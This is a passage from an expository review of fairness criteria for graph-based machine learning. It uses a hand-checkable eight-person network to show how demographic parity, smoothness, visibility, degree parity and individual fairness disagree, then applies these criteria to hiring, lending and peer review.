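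Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. On NBA, FairGNN had 73.0% accuracy and a parity gap of 1.2 points in Zhan and colleagues' tests, compared with 65.4% and 1.1 points in the June paper. On Pokec-n, its parity gap was 0.9 points in one paper and 7.7 in the other, partly because the June paper used a smaller sample of the network. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

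All of these studies measured parity between groups defined by age, race, sex, region or nationality. The main evidence on accuracy for protected groups defined by ties still comes from FairPSL and Fair-A3SL, which were tested mostly on small artificial datasets.

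## Where the notions disagree

The same set of decisions can look fair by one criterion and grossly unfair by another. A network of eight equally qualified people illustrates this and is small enough to check every calculation by hand. Four of them, a1 to a4, belong to group A, and the other four, b1 to b4, belong to group B. Seven form a chain in the order a3, a4, a1, a2, b1, b2, b4, with a tie between each person and the next. The eighth, b3, is tied only to b1. The tie between a2 and b1 is the only one that connects the two groups.

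### Three decisions about the same eight people

Suppose an employer considers three ways of choosing among them:

| | Even split: a1, a2, b1, b2 | Three from A: a1, a2, a4 | All of A: a1, a2, a3, a4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance gap between groups | 2/4 − 2/4 = 0 | 3/4 − 0/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 − 0/4 = 1 |
| Visibility in A (dissatisfied) | 3/4 = 0.75 (a4) | 3/4 = 0.75 (a3) | 4/4 = 1 (nobody) |
| Visibility in B (dissatisfied) | 2/4 = 0.50 (b3, b4) | 3/4 = 0.75 (b1) | 3/4 = 0.75 (b1) |
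| Ties joining unequal outcomes | 3 (a4–a1, b1–b3, b2–b4) | 2 (a3–a4, a2–b1) | 1 (a2–b1) |
| Acceptance gap between people with several ties and people with one | 4/5 − 0/3 = 0.80 | 3/5 − 0/3 = 0.60 | 3/5 − 1/3 = 0.27 |

The dissatisfied people are those who were rejected and have an accepted neighbour. The last row compares a1, a2, a4, b1 and b2, who have several ties, with a3, b3 and b4, who have one.

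Under demographic parity, the even split is best and giving every place to group A is worst. Smoothness along ties and degree parity reverse this ranking. With four places to fill, every selection has at least one unequal tie and a degree gap of at least 0.27. Giving every place to group A achieves both minimums, so no selection is better by either standard.

The Laplacian bias equals the number of unequal ties when tied pairs have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0. Jaccard similarity, which in this network compares only people two steps apart, gives the same order, with totals of 2.17, 1.58 and 1.08. The number of dissatisfied people also falls from three to two to one. An employer who wanted only to minimize complaints would choose all of A.

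Smoothness favours this result because the ties follow group lines. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues designed their filter to weaken the kind of pattern that fades slowest under smoothing. Here, that pattern is positive for every member of A and negative for every member of B, so for almost any starting scores, enough smoothing will put all four members of one group above all four members of the other.

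### Equal visibility when one group gets nothing

Accepting three people from A and no one from B still satisfies visibility parity, with a value of 0.75 in each group. In B, b1 knows an accepted person, but the other members know only rejected people, so the formula counts them as satisfied.

Widening the radius changes this. At radius 2, b2 and b3 can see a2's success through b1, and a3 can see a1's through a4. At radius 3, b4 can see a2 as well:

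| Visibility in A and B | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Three from A | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0 |
| All of A | 1 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |

At radius 1, the best choice under visibility parity is to accept three from A. At radius 2, the decisions already rank the same as under demographic parity. From radius 3 on, visibility equals the acceptance rate, which follows from Masrour and colleagues' theorem for connected networks.

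### Three sources of disagreement

Some of these disagreements are unavoidable, but others come from which people the employer chose. If the employer replaces b2 with b3 in the even split, the group gap stays at 0, visibility becomes 0.75 in both groups, the number of unequal ties falls to two and the degree gap to 0.27. This selection satisfies demographic parity and visibility parity exactly, and comes as close to degree parity as four places allow. Smoothness is the only measure on which selecting all of A still scores better.

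Disagreements between criteria can have three sources:

- Logical conflict: no decision can satisfy both criteria, apart from trivial ones such as accepting everyone.
- Different information: the criteria depend on different facts, so a decision can satisfy both, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.
- Different moral aims: the criteria can use the same facts but treat opposite results as fair.

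| Pair | Main source of disagreement | When they coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and smoothness | Logical conflict, if places are limited and ties follow group lines | Everyone gets the same decision, or tied people come from different groups in equal numbers |
| Demographic parity and individual fairness by qualifications | Logical conflict, if qualifications differ between groups | The groups have the same qualifications |
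| Demographic parity and visibility parity | Different information | The radius covers a connected network and someone in each merit class succeeds |
| Demographic parity and degree parity | Different information | One group has all the well-connected people and the other has all the rest |
| Smoothness and degree parity | Different information | Everyone gets the same decision |
| Demographic parity and graph counterfactual fairness | Different information | Everyone has the same chance, whatever anyone's group |
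| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Different moral aims | Everyone merits acceptance, as here |
| Smoothness and group-free inequality | Different moral aims | Everyone gets the same decision |

### Logical conflict

With four places, only accepting all of A or all of B leaves a single unequal tie. Accepting two people from each group leaves at least two, so an employer cannot have both demographic parity and the smoothest possible outcome. But this conflict depends on the network. If the eight people formed four separate pairs, each with one member of A and one of B, accepting two whole pairs would achieve both.

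Basing similarity on qualifications leads to a different conflict. Suppose the members of A now score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, while the members of B score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The four highest scores belong to three members of A and one of B. If the employer instead takes the best two from each group, it rejects the member of A who scored 0.6 but accepts the member of B with the same score.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. If predictions differ between groups, the smallest adjustment that achieves demographic parity must depend on group membership. Two people with the same prediction can then get different results because they belong to different groups. This violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant, because people at distance 0 must get the same result.

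Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the conflict is hard to avoid. They study the predictions that satisfy demographic parity while staying as close as possible to the original predictions in squared error. Under mild assumptions, these violate the Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Predictions that move only partway toward parity, losing as little accuracy as possible, also violate it.

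A looser rule requires people within a distance ε of each other to get results less than δ apart. Two equally qualified people may then get slightly different results, so the rule can be compatible with parity. This leeway helps with graded results such as interest rates, but not with final yes/no decisions, which are either identical or 1 apart.

Xu and Strohmer exclude constant predictions and lotteries, which satisfy both criteria trivially, because neither uses qualifications. This is reasonable when qualifications differ, but the original eight people are equally qualified, so a lottery leaves out nothing relevant. If the employer draws four names at random, everyone has a 50% chance, so chances don't differ by group, by number of ties or between neighbours.

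The result of the draw can still be very uneven. The draw selects two people from each group only 51% of the time, and all four from the same group 3% of the time. On average, it leaves four unequal ties, more than any decision in the first table. Whether a lottery is fair therefore depends on whether a criterion applies to people's chances or to what they get.

### When individual fairness brings group parity

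Dwork and colleagues also proved a theorem about when individual fairness guarantees demographic parity. As *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) restates it, the guarantee holds only if the Wasserstein distance between the groups is small. This distance is the average amount by which members of one group would have to change to match members of the other, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible.

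If distance measures the difference in qualifications, the distance between the two groups of equally qualified people is 0. Individual fairness then requires the same chance for everyone, which implies demographic parity.

If distance is measured in steps through the network, the groups are on average 3.5 steps apart. Suppose the rule allows chances to differ by 10 percentage points per step. The employer could give a3 an 80% chance, a4 70%, a1 60%, a2 50%, b1 40%, b2 and b3 30% each, and b4 20%. No two neighbours differ by more than 10 points, but the average chance is 65% in group A and 30% in group B. This 35-point gap is the largest the rule allows.

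The 2025 paper adds that the two notions cannot both hold when the groups are very different. This claim is too strong, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies both. A large distance between the groups removes the guarantee of parity but doesn't make parity impossible.

### Different information

An employer can choose four of the eight people in 70 ways, and 36 of these take two from each group. Of those 36, 30 also have the lowest possible degree gap. The even split in the first table is one of the six exceptions, so its poor result on degree parity is weak evidence about the criteria in general. Demographic parity depends on group labels and degree parity depends on ties, but in this example the employer can easily satisfy the first while coming close to the second.

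Meeting one criterion does not remove the need to check the other. In their 2024 work on degree bias, Subramonian and colleagues caution that reducing this bias does not necessarily give protected groups equal opportunity. All of A, for example, has the lowest possible degree gap but the highest possible group gap. It also scores the same as all of B on smoothness and degree parity, since both have one unequal tie and a degree gap of 0.27.

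Treating people with the same number of ties alike does not produce degree parity either. If the employer had five places and gave them to the five people with several ties, everyone with two ties would get the same result, as would everyone with one tie, but the degree gap would be 1. Subramonian and colleagues similarly point out that when software recommends contacts, well-connected people can still gain most of the new ties even if people with similar numbers of ties get similar scores.

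Graph counterfactual fairness depends on how the decisions were made, which the table doesn't show. An employer could accept all of A and none of B by chance in a lottery, or by accepting everyone who has at least half of their ties to members of A. The second rule never uses a candidate's own group, but it accepts a1 to a4 and rejects b1 to b4. The decisions are identical, but only the lottery would leave each person's chance of acceptance unchanged if their neighbours belonged to other groups.

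### Different moral aims

Smoothness and group-free inequality can rank the same decisions in opposite orders even when they use the same ties. With the two groups as the kernel, group-free inequality is 0 for the even split and 1 for all of A, but all of A has the fewest unequal ties and is therefore the smoothest. More data about this network would not settle the disagreement, because smoothness penalises differences between neighbours' outcomes, while group-free inequality penalises clustering of good outcomes.

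Notions that share a name can still differ. *GRAPHGINI* (2024), much like GUIDE, defines "group fairness" as equal levels of individual fairness in all groups. If we measure that level by the number of unequal ties within each group, choosing all of A is perfect because neither group has any. The even split has one unequal tie within A and two within B. A method could therefore be group-fair in this sense while giving every job to one group.

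Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that many supposed conflicts between individual and group fairness criteria are disagreements about why groups differ. Binns builds on two worldviews from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). Under "what you see is what you get", recorded scores reflect people's real qualifications. Under "we're all equal", differences between groups come from structural bias in how qualifications turn into scores.

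Friedler and colleagues connect individual fairness with the first view and group fairness with the second. Binns replies that each family has versions that suit either view:

| Assumed cause of group differences | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity by recorded scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity by scores adjusted for group disadvantage | Demographic parity |

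Equal calibration requires a predicted chance of success to be equally reliable in every group. If 70% of the people in group A with a predicted chance of 0.7 succeed, 70% of those in group B with the same predicted chance should succeed too.

In the example with unequal scores, suppose the employer concludes that unfair obstacles lowered the score of each member of B by 0.25. The adjusted scores in B are 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35. The top four candidates now include two from each group, and the rejected member of A who scored 0.6 no longer has the same score as anyone accepted. The logical conflict disappears because the employer has changed the measure of similarity.

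*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) similarly describes a hypothetical world in which protected attributes do not influence the outcome, and argues that the conflict between group and individual fairness disappears there.

These arguments show that the conflict is not always one of principle, but they don't resolve it. An adjustment of 0.1 instead of 0.25 would leave three places for A and one for B, and the scores don't show which adjustment is right. Agreeing on a worldview also doesn't reconcile parity with smoothness along ties. Even if everyone accepts that the eight people are equally qualified, the smoothest decision still gives all four places to one group.

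### Hiring

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs (2022)* proposes four questions for choosing a criterion: what a decision distributes, among whom, how, and which subgroups to compare. In hiring, the employer distributes a limited number of jobs among candidates who differ in ability. The main comparison should be between qualified candidates from different protected groups, which is the comparison equal opportunity makes. Dong and colleagues give job selection as a typical use of this criterion.

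A rejected male job applicant may complain that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns uses this example to show why an employer has to explain what it assumes about the qualifications. If women faced obstacles that lowered their recorded scores, comparing raw scores does not show that the man was better qualified. If women faced no such obstacles, his complaint is reasonable. As with loans, the record of who merited a job covers only the people who got one.

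An employer that uses referrals should also compare candidates with and without contacts. The even split in the first table satisfies equal opportunity between groups, but it rejects all three people with only one tie. Whether such a gap is justified depends on the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, suggests testing whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Selecting for contacts could pass that test when hiring a sales representative, but probably not when hiring a laboratory technician.

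Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), was defending disparate impact rules, which prohibit neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason. Federal agencies are retreating from these rules. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old disparate impact guidelines. The rules are still in the Civil Rights Act, so an employer has reason to keep comparing groups. They would not help the three poorly connected candidates, because the even split leaves no gap between protected groups.

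Visibility can help an employer anticipate how staff will react. Masrour and colleagues note that discrimination against one qualified member of an underrepresented group also affects other members who see it. Charpentier suggests publishing comparative statistics to reduce perceived unfairness. In the eight-person network, publishing every outcome after the even split would equalize visibility at 0.50 in both groups, but only by making a3 dissatisfied as well. Publishing every outcome after selecting all of A would have a much larger effect, lowering visibility in group B from 0.75 to 0.

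### Lending

Much of the disagreement in the first table arises because the bank has only enough money to lend to four of the eight people. If it could lend to all eight, and all of them would repay, every criterion in the table would be satisfied.

Now suppose b4 would default and the bank lends to the other seven. The group gap is 0.25, the degree gap is 0.33 and there is one unequal tie. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so equal opportunity holds between the groups and between people with many and few ties. Visibility is 1 in both groups, because b4 compares only with other people who would default and there are none. The correct decision therefore satisfies all the criteria that take repayment into account and none of the others.

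This makes equal opportunity a better main test for lending than demographic parity, especially because a loan that the borrower cannot repay can harm the borrower as well as the bank. If the bank's model uses network data, equal opportunity is also an appropriate test between people with many ties and people with few. Smoothness is not an appropriate test, because it would penalise people for their neighbours' defaults. If the model uses contacts, the bank should also test whether the contacts' protected attributes affect its decisions.

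The case for demographic parity is that repayment records may be biased. Binns imagines a bank whose clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so that women's records look worse. In a widely used German credit dataset, Binns found that women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to have a good record. That gap alone doesn't show why the records differ. A bank with evidence of unequal treatment should correct the affected records. If it can't identify them, parity is a reasonable substitute.

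US lenders face less federal pressure to look for such gaps than they used to. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as other federal agencies have. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued over those changes on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Whatever the court decides, lenders can still use these comparisons to find creditworthy applicants they have been refusing.

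### Peer review

Papers submitted to a conference differ in quality, so the most useful comparison is between papers of similar quality whose authors have different affiliations or reputations. Equal opportunity is the appropriate notion for this comparison, with groups defined by a tie to an institution. However, quality is usually measured by reviewers' ratings, which may be biased. Demographic parity doesn't rely on the ratings, but it is justified only if the organisers have reason to think that quality doesn't differ between the groups.

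Smoothness along co-author ties would be a poor criterion, because one strong paper does not make a collaborator's other papers strong. Degree parity between papers has a similar problem, since productive researchers have more ties and may also write better papers.

There is a stronger case for considering perceived fairness at a conference than in lending, because a conference depends on researchers who submit papers and review without pay. But at ICLR 2020, visibility at radius 1 was lower for the group with the higher acceptance rate, so organisers would do better to ask authors directly how fair they think the decisions are.

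Organisers can also act on a suspected cause of bias by hiding authors' names from reviewers, which Salimi and colleagues' results support. This does not require anyone to choose between fairness criteria. However, reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper, and hiding names from reviewers does not prevent biased decisions by organisers who can still see them.
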